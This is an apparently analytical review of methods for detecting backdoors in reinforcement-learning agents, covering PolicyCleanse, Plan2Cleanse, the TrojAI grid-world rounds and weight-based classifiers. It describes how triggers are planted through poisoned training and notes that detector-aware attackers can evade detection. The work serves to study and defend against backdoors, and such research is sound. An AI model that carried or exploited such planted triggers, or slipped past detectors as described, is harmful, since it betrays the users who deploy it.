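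The timing of the trigger raises another doubt about the Sumo results. In most games, Wang and colleagues had the opponent show the trigger at the start. In Sumo, where an untouched fall only causes a tie, they delayed it by about 60 steps. Each of PolicyCleanse's attempts lasts 60 steps, so it ends at about the time the trigger would begin. If Guo and colleagues kept the delay when they trained their Sumo agents, the detector never tested the part of the game where the backdoor was meant to work. Its detections would then be due more to the agents' general sensitivity than to the planted trigger.

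The planted behaviour was also weak in the original Sumo attack. The trigger raised the trojaned agent's loss rate only slightly, from 29.7% to 34.4%, while its tie rate rose from 42.2% to 54.7%.

The test does not include Sumo with ants. Guo and colleagues tried dozens of times to implant the backdoor, but the trojaned ants mostly stood still, and the games became very long and usually ended in a tie. When asked about this, Wang and colleagues, who developed the attack, said that an ant is so stable that both players tend to stay where they are. Their own Sumo experiments had used only humanoids.

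Dropping these agents was reasonable, because a network in which the attack failed can't fairly count as trojaned, and labeling it clean would not be a real mistake. But clean Sumo ants don't depend on a working attack, and 50 of them would have been a useful extra test for false alarms. Without them, all the evidence on how PolicyCleanse handles clean ants comes from one game.

The clean ants would probably have passed. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat clean agents and had much less success against Sumo ants than against Sumo humanoids. They suggest this is because an ant opponent can influence fewer of the agent's observations, since its joint positions take 15 numbers and a humanoid's take 24. So the omission probably didn't hide any false alarms on ants, though the clean humanoids are a greater worry.

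### Clean agents that can be made to lose

Even without a backdoor, an agent can have weaknesses that an opponent's moves exploit. Gleave and colleagues showed this in the same family of games, with agents that OpenAI had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps of self-play. They froze each "victim" agent and trained a new opponent against it with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that PolicyCleanse also uses.

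In You Shall Not Pass, the trained opponent won 86% of games against the runner, while a normal opponent won 47%. Instead of blocking, the trained opponent dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed starting position, the runner won 99% of games, so seeing the opponent's body was enough to make it fail.

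In Sumo, where an opponent that lies down loses immediately, the trained opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three clean humanoids fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the method produced win rates of 62% and 45%, lower than those of the best normal opponents. So either some clean agents lack this kind of weakness or this method can't find it. The 86% in You Shall Not Pass comes from one victim, the only one OpenAI had released for that game.

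Much stronger agents can have similar gaps. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to exploit one particular agent, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained one against KataGo, a program that plays Go. KataGo lost 247 of 250 games to this adversary when playing without its usual search through future moves. It passed its turn in all 247, although passing guaranteed a loss, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. A fixed rule against such passes stopped the adversary from winning, which confirmed the cause. Nobody had planted this behaviour. The researchers conjecture that the adversary's games were very different from those KataGo had seen in training.

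Given all this, it is surprising that PolicyCleanse found nothing on its clean agents. Guo and colleagues give that result as their main reason for thinking that their pseudo-triggers are not natural trojans. Their other reason is that most pseudo-triggers lay close to the real trigger and away from ordinary moves on the t-SNE map.

Distance from ordinary moves is weak evidence, because natural weaknesses also lie outside ordinary play. Gleave and colleagues used the same mapping technique on the activity inside the victim's network and found that it clearly separated games against the trained adversary from games against a normal opponent. Closeness to the real trigger is better evidence, but it is clear only for humanoids.

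The failure to find weaknesses in clean agents is the stronger argument, but the search was short. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps and let it act for the whole game. PolicyCleanse's opponent acts for only 10 steps against a humanoid before it has to stop. Even if it made ten attempts in each of 2,500 rounds of training, at 60 steps per attempt, it would get only 1.5 million steps of experience per seed. Its task is easier in that it has to succeed from only one set of starting conditions, while the adversary has to win from many. But it would miss a weakness that takes longer to exploit or to learn.

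PolicyCleanse's rule for humanoids would not protect clean agents from being flagged by a better trigger search. The detector accepts a trigger when the humanoid falls, and the runner in You Shall Not Pass fell when it faced an adversary. It is not known whether the runner would fall within the detector's 60-step window. An experimenter could test this by training an adversary against each clean humanoid and applying PolicyCleanse's rule to the resulting games. Gleave and colleagues needed about eight hours on four processor cores to train one adversary, so 50 clean agents would take around 400 hours on the same hardware.

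A longer, more thorough search would find backdoors that the present one misses, but it would also find more of the natural weaknesses in clean agents. The detector may raise no false alarms partly because its search is too limited to find those weaknesses. If so, a more thorough search could increase the false positive rate.

Retraining clean agents before the test would not reliably remove the problem either. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its adversary, the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

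Researchers in TrojAI found natural weaknesses, or "natural trojans", in other kinds of models. Reese and colleagues attribute them to wrong shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. They see some value in this for safety, because methods for finding trojans can also help find and repair ordinary flaws.

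A false alarm on a clean agent may still be useful to a user, because a robot that falls over when it sees an opponent lying down has a problem even if nobody planted it. But calling the agent "trojaned" also implies that someone tampered with it, and a user deciding whether to trust the supplier needs that to be correct.

Replaying a pseudo-trigger against several clean agents trained separately for the same game can help distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness. If the clean agents collapse too, the cause is probably a shared natural weakness. If only the suspected agent collapses, a backdoor becomes more likely, though one agent can also have a natural weakness that the others lack. This check requires a reference set of clean agents, which PolicyCleanse does not otherwise need.

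The perfect score also doesn't cover attackers who prepare for the detector. In a test with one agent per game, Guo and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about PolicyCleanse could avoid it, but doing so weakened the attack by more than 19.6%. They think this gives attackers little incentive to try, but acknowledge that a more advanced attack might avoid detection and keep its strength.

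## Plan2Cleanse: a 2026 re-test on robots and a wireless network

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published Plan2Cleanse, a detector that searches for the same kind of action triggers as PolicyCleanse but uses a different search method. They compared the two on trojaned agents they had trained themselves, so their experiment is also an independent check of PolicyCleanse. As a baseline, they ran a search that tries random moves, which Guo and colleagues had not included in their test.

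### A tree search in place of a trained opponent

PolicyCleanse trains a new opponent for every seed. Plan2Cleanse instead searches directly for a harmful sequence of moves, without any training, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Both need a simulator and the target's rewards, but not its weights.

The tree starts from one position in the game. Each branch is an action that the opponent could take, and it leads to the position that results after the target has responded. A path of ten branches is therefore a sequence of ten opponent moves. The search repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

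1. It follows existing branches down to a position that it will explore further.
2. It samples a new opponent action there. With probability ω it draws from all possible actions, and otherwise from the neighbourhood of the best action tried so far at that position.
3. It simulates the action and plays on to a fixed depth.
4. It scores the sequence by the reward that the target has lost.
5. It passes the best score back up the tree, so that later rounds favour the branches that led to it.

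The detector then replays the highest-scoring sequences and keeps those that reliably make the target fail. Failure again means a collapse in reward for ants and a fall for humanoids.

The neighbourhood in step 2 is a Voronoi cell, the set of all actions closer to the best one than to any other action tried at that position. Suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.8, 0 and 0.6. If 0.6 did the most damage, its cell runs from 0.3 to 1. If the next sample is 0.9 and does even more damage, the new best cell runs only from 0.75 to 1. The search divides promising regions more and more finely, while occasional draws from the whole range keep it from settling on one of them too early.

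The score of an opponent action a in position s follows the rule

Q(s, a) = −R_T + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here R_T is the target's reward for that step, s′ is the position that follows, and the maximum is taken over the opponent actions already tried there. A trigger may be one harmful continuation among hundreds of harmless ones, so an average would dilute its effect. The maximum can also keep results that are high only by chance, which is a good reason to replay the candidates before accepting them.

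Plan2Cleanse's tree search repeatedly returns to positions in the middle of a game, so the simulator must be able to restore or exactly recreate them. It must also restore the target's memory, if the target has one. PolicyCleanse only needs a simulator that can restart the game.

Even a guided search covers very little of what an opponent could do. Chen and colleagues searched to a depth of 60 steps for ants and 10 for humanoids, so one sequence of opponent actions has 480 numbers for an ant and 170 for a humanoid. They acknowledge that the search can miss a rare trigger and suggest repeating it with several seeds. The reward can guide the search towards a trigger only if sequences close to the trigger already do some damage.

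### Weak humanoid backdoors and an infected phone network

For each environment, Chen and colleagues trained ten trojaned agents with the *BACKDOORL* method, mixing 2,000 normal episodes with 500 poisoned ones. They designed some triggers by hand, such as bending a particular limb, and took others from random action sequences. They ran each search on 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed.

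Both robot tests used Run to Goal, leaving out Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. The omission of Sumo matters little, since the trojaned agents in that game had collapsed in front of almost anything. You Shall Not Pass is a more serious omission because Gleave and colleagues made a clean runner fall in that game by having its opponent lie on the ground, so a stronger search would be most likely to raise a false alarm there.

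The humanoid backdoors were fairly weak. When an opponent showed the trigger, trojaned humanoids won 34.7% of their games and a clean one won 47.0%. In Wang and colleagues' original attack on the same game, the trigger cut the win rate to 9.9%. The 47.0% is also useful because the original attack experiments never showed how a clean agent fares against a trigger.

The third environment, mobile-env, simulates a mobile phone network. The agent decides which base station serves each device and how much power to allocate. Chen and colleagues use it to represent O-RAN, an open design for radio networks that lets separate AI programs manage different parts. One device belongs to the attacker and sends the agent a crafted sequence of signal measurements. A sequence counts as a trigger if it disrupts another device's connection even though that device's signal had been stable.

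Plan2Cleanse sorted the trojaned controllers into three groups, whose backdoors responded to their triggers almost every time, moderately often or rarely. A backdoor that rarely responds is less useful to an attacker but also gives a detector less to find.

### How often each search found a trigger

The table shows the average TDSR, the share of seeds on which each search found a trigger, after 1,000 episodes.

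| Trojaned agents | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Humanoids | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Wireless, almost always respond | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Wireless, sometimes respond | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Wireless, rarely respond | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The humanoid results support the main idea behind PolicyCleanse. Its trained opponents found triggers on twenty times as many seeds as random moves did, so they must have learned something about what makes these agents fall.

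Learning made no measurable difference on ants. PolicyCleanse and random search differ by 0.9 percentage points, while their standard deviations are 17.5 and 23.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that random moves have a reasonable chance of setting off the backdoor because an ant has a more limited range of movement. Each seed allows 1,000 attempts, so if every random attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about one in 1,100 would be enough to produce a hit on 58.6% of seeds.

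For the ants that PolicyCleanse detected, a user could have got the same result by trying random moves, without training a neural network. Random search is also easier to run, since its attempts don't depend on one another. Plan2Cleanse did improve on random search, which shows that rewards contain useful guidance even for ants and that PolicyCleanse did not use it successfully within 1,000 episodes.

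The random hits could also be false alarms. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for an abnormal loss of reward from 500 random sequences, and random search then tries up to 1,000 more. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, at least one of these would cross the threshold by chance on about 3% of seeds. But a robot's rewards may not be normally distributed. If an ant occasionally stumbles for ordinary reasons, one attempt in 1,100 could cross the threshold without any backdoor, and a sample of 500 would be too small to reveal this. Running the same random search on clean ants would show how many of the hits come from backdoors.

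### One thousand episodes or three thousand

The comparison depends on when the search stops. PolicyCleanse trains a neural network that starts out making nearly random moves and needs experience before it improves, so a short budget hurts it more than it hurts a tree search. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between their 60.9% on humanoids and the original 80% to their shorter budget of 1,000 episodes instead of 3,000. Guo and colleagues say PolicyCleanse generally finds at least one trigger within 1,000 rounds of training, which takes about two and a half hours for a humanoid.

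If 80% is right for the longer search, the budget explains about half of the gap on humanoids, and Plan2Cleanse would still be almost 20 points ahead. There is no such figure for ants or the wireless network. With three times as many episodes, PolicyCleanse might overtake random search on ants, or it might stay where it is because it has settled on an unproductive kind of move. The test therefore shows that Plan2Cleanse finds triggers with less interaction. It is weaker evidence about which detector finds more triggers when computing time is plentiful, as it may be for someone auditing a single agent before use.

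Chen and colleagues also measured the number of simulated steps per trigger found. For humanoids it was 46 with Plan2Cleanse and 765 with PolicyCleanse, and for ants it was 384 and 1,296. The 46 steps for humanoids are surprisingly few. At a depth of ten steps, they amount to fewer than five complete sequences, and the first few sequences of a tree search are close to random. Yet random search failed on 97% of humanoid seeds even with 1,000 attempts. The likely explanation is that the average includes every trigger found, and that after the first success the search quickly finds many similar sequences nearby. If so, the average shows how quickly Plan2Cleanse collects triggers, which helps in blocking them later. A user who only wants to know whether an agent has a backdoor needs the number of steps to the first trigger, which is probably much higher.

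### Backdoors that rarely respond

The wireless results show how much detection depends on the backdoor itself. PolicyCleanse did as well as Plan2Cleanse on controllers that almost always responded to their trigger, but its TDSR fell from 94.9% to 48.4% and then to 12.1% as responses became rarer. Plan2Cleanse fell from 93.6% to 73.5%. (In their text, Chen and colleagues call the two comparable on the middle group, but their own figures show a gap of 42 points there.)

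Rare responses probably hurt a learning opponent because they make its feedback unreliable. It may try nearly the right sequence several times, see no effect, and learn to avoid it. Plan2Cleanse keeps the best score any sequence has achieved, so a single success is enough to draw the search back to the same region. This would explain why Plan2Cleanse lost less, but nobody has tested it, for example by replacing the best score with an average.

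A search can find reliable triggers for a backdoor that rarely responds to the attacker's own trigger, possibly because the response depends on the starting conditions. The attacker's fixed sequence may work from only a few of them, while the detector searches for a separate sequence for each seed and replays it under the same conditions. The detector could therefore succeed on far more seeds than the attacker's trigger does.

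Random search found almost nothing in any of the three groups, including the one where the planted trigger nearly always worked. A backdoor can evidently respond reliably to its trigger and to almost nothing else. In contrast, random moves set off the trojaned ants on most seeds. The wireless backdoors are therefore a better test of a search than the ants, and Plan2Cleanse has a clear lead on the two harder groups.

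Distance from the base station also affected the results. In a separate experiment with six trojaned controllers per setting, Chen and colleagues grouped scenarios by the highest data rate a device could reach without an attack, from more than 5 GB/s near the station to less than 0.5 GB/s far from it. In the far group, Plan2Cleanse found triggers on 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40%. Near the station, the two performed about equally, and both had more difficulty finding triggers because a strong signal masks the effect of the trojaned controller's bad decisions.

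A user should therefore search with devices at several distances, even if most real devices will be close to a station. But when a device is far from the station, a clean controller may also drop its weak connection after a strange series of measurements. Requiring that the signal was stable beforehand should rule out some of these cases, but only tests on clean controllers in the far group could show how many.

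### Untriggered agents and clean agents

The results contain another row, labelled "Normal", with a TDSR of exactly zero in all five groups. These are trojaned agents whose trigger never appears, not clean agents. Chen and colleagues use them to confirm that the agents don't fail spontaneously and that the detector doesn't mistake ordinary play for a trigger.

That is a sensible check on the rule for accepting triggers, and using the same trojaned agents keeps training method and network type from affecting the comparison. But it provides little evidence about false alarms, which arise in searches for ways to make a clean agent fail. The paper calls this row "a reliable lower bound on false positives", but a lower bound of zero holds for every detector. To decide whether to trust an alarm, a user needs an upper bound, which has to come from searches on clean agents.

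Before testing the trojaned agents, Chen and colleagues ran the full detection procedure on clean agents in every environment, and it found no valid triggers. They describe this test in two sentences and do not say how many clean agents they tested or how they had trained them.

The number of clean agents tested per environment strongly affects how much a perfect result shows. With one, a detector that wrongly flags half of all clean agents would still pass in any given environment half of the time. With ten, the same as the number of trojaned agents, a perfect result would still leave room for a false positive rate of up to 26%. The corresponding limit in PolicyCleanse's test was 5.8%. Plan2Cleanse therefore offers weaker evidence on false alarms than PolicyCleanse, which it set out to improve on.

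As in PolicyCleanse's test, the search might succeed on trojaned agents partly because imitation training makes them fragile. The humanoid results are a reason to check this. The planted triggers lowered the win rate by only about 12 points compared with a clean agent, yet Plan2Cleanse could make the trojaned humanoids fall on 99.7% of seeds. Both figures can be true, because falling and losing are different measures and the search adapts its moves to each seed. But the search may also be finding ways to topple these agents that have little to do with the backdoor.

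Chen and colleagues also tested inaccurate rewards by adding random noise to the rewards of ants and humanoids. They report "zero false positives over 100,000 evaluation episodes", and the TDSR hardly changed. But an episode is a much smaller unit than an agent. A full search of one agent takes 500,000 episodes (1,000 on each of 500 seeds), so the noise experiment covers a fifth of the episodes the detector can run on a single clean agent. Even if all the episodes were independent, zero false positives in 100,000 would be consistent with a rate of 0.003% per episode, or about 15 false positives in one full search.

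Plan2Cleanse also tests a reward that arrives only at the end of a game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The TDSR stayed close to 100% on both ants and humanoids, averaged over 30 seeds. For ants, this test could be too easy to pass. The usual rule flags rewards that are far from the median relative to their spread, measured by the median absolute deviation. If more than half of the reference games end in a win, the median is +1 and the spread is zero. Any loss would then count as a collapse, and a clean ant that sometimes loses would look trojaned. If the detector used that rule here, testing clean ants matters more in this experiment than in any other.

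The best evidence that the detector finds real backdoors is that, in every environment, the sequences its search found were closer to a planted trigger than a clean agent's sequences were. Chen and colleagues compared 100 sequences of each kind with one planted trigger per environment. For humanoids, the average distance was 2.51 for found sequences and 3.70 for clean ones. For ants, it was 1.88 for found sequences and 2.38 for clean ones. The ant result improves on PolicyCleanse, whose map of moves had left the real trigger on the border between ordinary moves and pseudo-triggers.

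Comparing the search's sequences with a clean agent's moves weakens this evidence somewhat. A clean agent makes sensible moves, a small part of what its body can do, while the search samples from the whole range. The search's sequences might be closer to an unnatural movement, such as a deliberately bent limb, just because they are unnatural too. A better comparison would be with sequences that the search tried and that did no harm. If the successful sequences are closer to the planted trigger than the harmless ones, the backdoor is the most plausible reason.

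### From shares of seeds to verdicts on agents

Chen and colleagues report how often a search succeeds, but not how many successes make an agent count as trojaned. Their paper therefore gives no verdicts for individual agents, no miss rate and no overall accuracy. With a TDSR of 12.1%, PolicyCleanse could have missed most of the rarely responding controllers or detected all of them.

Under Guo and colleagues' rule, one hit on any seed is enough to catch an agent. The next table shows how many seeds a user would need for a 95% chance of catching an agent, assuming every agent in a group has the average TDSR and the seeds are independent.

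| Trojaned agents | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Humanoids | 1 | 4 | 99 |
| Wireless, almost always respond | 2 | 2 | 229 |
| Wireless, sometimes respond | 2 | 5 | 149 |
| Wireless, rarely respond | 3 | 24 | 199 |

All of these numbers are below 500, the number of seeds in the experiment. With that many seeds, even random search would miss an agent with the average TDSR less than 0.2% of the time in every group. All three methods might therefore have caught every trojaned agent. In that case, a paper that reported only whether each agent was caught would have shown no difference between the methods.

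Averages can hide agents that are much harder to detect. For PolicyCleanse on rarely responding controllers, the standard deviation is 13.3 points around a mean of 12.1%, so the search may have found almost nothing on some of them. An agent with a TDSR of zero would pass as clean however many seeds the user tried. Hit counts for each of the ten agents would have shown whether any were this hard to detect.

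A high TDSR is still valuable because a user can stop after a few seeds, which saves computing and gives a clean agent fewer chances to produce a false hit. At a false-hit rate of 0.1% per seed, searching 199 seeds would flag 18% of clean agents, while searching three would flag only 0.3%. This favours Plan2Cleanse over random search if their false-hit rates are similar, but a stronger search probably also finds more natural weaknesses. To compare the detectors properly, an experimenter would give each enough seeds to reach the same miss rate and then count false alarms on a large set of clean agents.

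## The TrojAI grid-world rounds: detectors judged on hidden agents

In TrojAI, unlike in the PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse tests, developers never see the agents their detectors are tested on. Teams from universities and companies submit detectors to a test server run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Four rounds between July 2023 and October 2024 used a total of 1,912 reinforcement-learning agents, about a tenth of the programme's models.

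Each team packages its detector as a container, a single file with the program and everything it needs to run. The server runs the detector on the test agents in a virtual machine without a network connection and returns the scores. According to Reese and colleagues, if the teams had received the test agents, people could have inspected them by hand and solved part of the problem themselves.

### Lava, coloured walls and moving blocks

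In LavaWorld, the round of July 2023, the agent must cross a grid from the top left corner to a green square at the bottom right. A line of deadly lava runs across the middle, with one safe square as a bridge. The agent sees only the 7×7 block of squares in front of it. Three whole numbers describe each square, so an observation is a list of 147 numbers, normally between 0 and 10. If the agent reaches the goal at step t of at most T steps, it earns 1 − 0.9t/T, and otherwise it earns nothing. For example, an agent that uses a fifth of the allowed steps to reach the goal earns 0.82.

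The trigger changes every number o in the observation to a·o + b, where a and b are constants chosen by the evaluation team. With a = 1 and b = 3, for example, every number would rise by 3. The team rewarded the agent for walking into the lava while the trigger was active. An attacker could use this backdoor only by tampering with the signal between the agent's sensor and its network.

The August 2023 round used a more realistic trigger, one that an attacker could create by arranging objects in the agent's surroundings, without access to its sensor. In Randomized LavaWorld, the lava squares lie at random positions that always leave a path to the goal, and the trigger is a cross of five lava squares in the agent's view. Such a cross rarely occurs by chance. From the time the agent saw one until the episode ended, the team rewarded it only for stepping onto one of those five squares.

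In Colorful Memory, the September 2024 round, an agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor that ends in a T, and has to remember the object so that it can turn towards the matching one. The walls have random colours, and a particular pattern of colours makes a trojaned agent choose the wrong object. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent chooses, so a trojaned agent has to remember the trigger too.

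The last of these rounds, in October 2024, replaced the grid world with a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a physics simulator. A wheeled robot drives to a green target and avoids a red obstacle while several blocks move around at random. The robot senses the distance and direction of everything around it. If the blocks are in certain positions relative to a trojaned robot, such as following or flanking it, the robot drives toward the obstacle instead.

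This is the closest TrojAI came to the action triggers in the PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse tests, because the backdoor responds to how other things move. But the blocks don't compete with the robot. The evaluation team briefly tried to implant backdoors in agents that share an environment with other agents, but didn't build a round from them.

The next table gives the number of agents in each round. The average size of an agent is the total size of a round's weights divided by its number of agents.

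| Round | Labelled training agents | Hidden test agents | Average size of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 238 | 238 | 0.3 MB |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 296 | 69 MB |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 48 | 33 MB |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 80 | 1.0 MB |

Huster and colleagues list two network architectures for each of the lava rounds. A simple fully connected network is enough for those tasks, while Colorful Memory needs something like a recurrent network. In Safety Gymnasium, half the test agents had shallower networks than the rest, and half had narrower ones.

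Roughly half of the agents across the programme were trojaned, but the share in each round is less clear. For the August 2023 training agents, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* gives the share only as "a known percentage". Calculations below that depend on this share assume it is half.

### Near-perfect rankings, uneven probabilities

Reese and colleagues analysed three of the four rounds. They excluded rounds that teams had solved too quickly, which may be why the first LavaWorld round is missing.

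| Round | Detectors in the average | Teams | Mean AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 19 | 5 | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory | 17 | 5 | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 8 | 4 | 0.950 | 0.294 |

These averages include only detectors that had a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85, and that gave results for more than half of the agents. The mean AUC therefore could not have fallen below 0.85, however many submissions failed to meet these criteria. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier would not have qualified, because its cross-entropy in Randomized LavaWorld was 0.69.

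The 19 detectors also represent fewer than 19 methods, because a team could submit many versions of one detector and every version that passed the thresholds counted. Two teams supplied 11 of the 19, and all 11 had nearly perfect AUCs. An average over each team's best detector would have been easier to interpret.

Still, the agents in these rounds were easier to judge than some other models in the programme. In two of the rounds on malware and network traffic, no detectors met Reese and colleagues' original thresholds for analysis, so they had to relax them.

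In Randomized LavaWorld, the detectors from the teams Perspecta and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers ranked the agents about equally well but assigned them different probabilities. Both had a mean AUC of 0.999. If half of the 296 agents were trojaned, each detector put only about 22 of the 21,904 possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean agent in the wrong order. But Perspecta's mean cross-entropy was 0.448, and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's was 0.128. A detector would score 0.448 if it gave the correct answer a probability of 64% for every agent, and 0.128 if it gave the correct answer a probability of 88%.

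Perspecta put few agents in the wrong order, so its high cross-entropy must come mostly from probabilities that were too cautious or shifted in one direction. Overly cautious probabilities cause few errors at a threshold of 0.5, but a shift can put many agents on the wrong side of it. The two averages can't show which happened.

A lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a better detector either. In an earlier round on malware classifiers, one team restricted its detector's output to two values, 0 and 0.92. This gave the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another submission had a higher cross-entropy, 0.244, but separated trojaned and clean models better, with an AUC of 0.992.

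### Wrong verdicts and the agents behind them

Reese and colleagues give no false positive rates or miss rates for these rounds, but they break down the detectors' accuracy by properties of the agents, and adding up the groups gives the overall accuracy. The selected detectors were right in 710 of 816 verdicts (87%) in Colorful Memory and 573 of 640 (90%) in Safety Gymnasium. Even these detectors, which Reese and colleagues had selected for their good scores, were wrong about 10% to 13% of agents, despite mean AUCs of about 0.95.

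It is unclear how many of these errors were false alarms. In Colorful Memory, the detectors were right 77% of the time on 16 agents with no recorded pattern for one of the triggers, and 92% of the time on the other 32. Clean agents have no trigger, so they are probably in the group of 16. If that group is the clean agents, false alarms were more common than misses. But if half of the 48 agents were clean, there would be 24 of them, too many for that group. The group may contain both clean and trojaned agents, or the round may have had fewer clean agents than usual.

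The later test sets are also small. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 24 clean agents in Colorful Memory could still have a false positive rate of up to 11.7%. The limit is 7.2% for the 40 clean agents in Safety Gymnasium and 2.0% for the 148 in Randomized LavaWorld. Only the LavaWorld limit is lower than the 5.8% from each of PolicyCleanse's games.

Agents that performed well were harder to classify. In Colorful Memory, 95% of the detectors' verdicts were correct for agents that averaged a reward below 0.915 without the trigger, compared with 85% for the rest. In Safety Gymnasium, accuracy fell from 94% to 84% for agents that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in one of the test settings. An attacker who wants people to use an agent has reason to make it perform well, so the average accuracy may overstate how well detectors work on the agents that matter most.

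Reliable backdoors were not easier to find. When a Colorful Memory agent's recorded success rate in the poisoned setting was 100%, the detectors were right 85% of the time, compared with 89% for other agents. This is surprising because searches in Chen and colleagues' wireless experiment had the most trouble with backdoors that rarely responded. One possible reason for the difference is that a search yields information only when the backdoor responds, while a detector that reads the weights doesn't need a response.

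These differences are based on few agents. The 816 verdicts in Colorful Memory come from 17 detectors that all judged the same 48 agents, so one unusual agent can shift the result for a whole group. A single agent with its own colour pattern misled 12 of the 17 detectors. Reese and colleagues calculate their error margins from the number of verdicts, which makes the margins too narrow. For Randomized LavaWorld, which had more agents, their statistical model of the detectors' mistakes was too inaccurate to show which agents caused those mistakes.

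### How a linear classifier reads the weights

Unlike a search such as PolicyCleanse, which has to make an agent fail, a weight-based detector never runs the agent. Implanting a backdoor changes the network's weights, and the detector learns what that change looks like from agents labelled clean or trojaned.

Huster and colleagues' detector is one of the simplest of this kind. They asked whether a straight boundary could separate clean models from trojaned ones if each weight counted as one coordinate of a point. Their standard version works as follows:

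1. It takes labelled clean and trojaned models with the same architecture, so that every model has the same tensors (blocks of weights) with the same sizes.
2. If all the models started as copies of one pretrained model, it subtracts that model's weights. What remains is the change during later training.
3. It divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its weights, so that the overall scale of a tensor doesn't matter.
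4. It trains a small classifier on each tensor alone, checks it on labelled models that it has set aside, and keeps the 25 tensors that work best. Otherwise a huge tensor could crowd out a small one that carries more information.
5. It tests each remaining weight alone and keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from trojaned models.
6. It fits a logistic regression to these 1,000 weights, which turns them into a probability.

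In step 5, the detector computes an AUC for each weight, treating the weight as a detector by itself, and scores the weight by how far that AUC is from 0.5. A weight with an AUC of 0.8 is usually larger in trojaned models, and one with an AUC of 0.2 is usually smaller in them. Both are equally informative, so both score 0.3. A weight with an AUC of 0.5 scores 0 because it doesn't help distinguish trojaned models from clean ones.

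The logistic regression in step 6 has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)).

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the selected weights of the agent under test, and p is the probability that it is trojaned. Training chooses the coefficients w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled models. Suppose the detector used only two weights, with coefficients 2 and −1, and b = −1. For an agent whose two weights are 1.2 and −0.5, the sum is 2.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.9, and p is 0.87.

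With 1,000 features and perhaps 100 models, a regression can easily fit the training data by chance. Huster and colleagues therefore penalize large coefficients. To choose the penalty's strength, they hold out 10% of the labelled models 30 times for each candidate value, and take the value with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out models.

Comparing weights by position is also difficult because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and the weight in position 17 of one has no particular relation to the weight in position 17 of the other. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each tensor by size, which discards their positions but keeps all their values. A tensor with the weights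 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 becomes −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 whatever the original order.

Sorting helped a lot on image classifiers trained from random weights. For one network that reads handwritten digits, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. It did not help on the TrojAI agents, even though they also started from random weights. In the first LavaWorld round, the AUC was 1.00 with or without sorting, and in Randomized LavaWorld it was 0.89 without sorting and 0.87 with it. Perhaps the most informative weights were in places with a fixed order, such as the output layer, where each position stands for one action. A list of the 1,000 selected weights would show whether they were.

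### From small agents to large ones

Huster and colleagues tested seven versions of their detector on both lava rounds. In the first round, all seven had an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00 and a cross-entropy of at most 0.10. In Randomized LavaWorld, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and the cross-entropy from 0.65 to 0.79. Both rounds had almost the same number of labelled agents, so a shortage of training data can't explain the worse results.

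The new trigger may have made the backdoors harder to detect, perhaps because an agent needs fewer changes to its network to respond to a cross of lava than to a shift in all 147 numbers. But the agents also became about 200 times larger. Huster and colleagues and Reese and colleagues suspect that spare capacity makes a backdoor harder to see in the weights, because the network can spread the necessary changes over many parameters that its main task hardly uses. Since the trigger and the size changed together, we can't tell from these two rounds which mattered more. Training small and large agents on the same task with the same trigger would separate the two effects.

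Other detectors' results show that the larger agents did contain enough information for detection. The best competing results in Randomized LavaWorld were an AUC of 1.0 and a cross-entropy of 0.06. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley also used only the weights, but summarised each tensor by statistics such as its minimum, mean and norm (a measure of its overall size). Its classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first lava round and 0.95 in the second.

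That detector took 616 seconds to check all the agents in the first round and 1,002 seconds in the second, or about three seconds per agent. PolicyCleanse takes hours to search one agent. A weight-based detector may be the only practical choice for screening thousands of agents.

A weight-based detector is faster than a trigger search, but it produces only a probability, which the user has no direct way to check. A search produces a pseudo-trigger, which the user can replay to watch the agent fail. Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two by checking the weights first, then searching for triggers in the agents flagged by that check. This would work well if the first check rarely missed a trojaned agent, because the agents it passed would never be searched.

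### Why the reference set has to match

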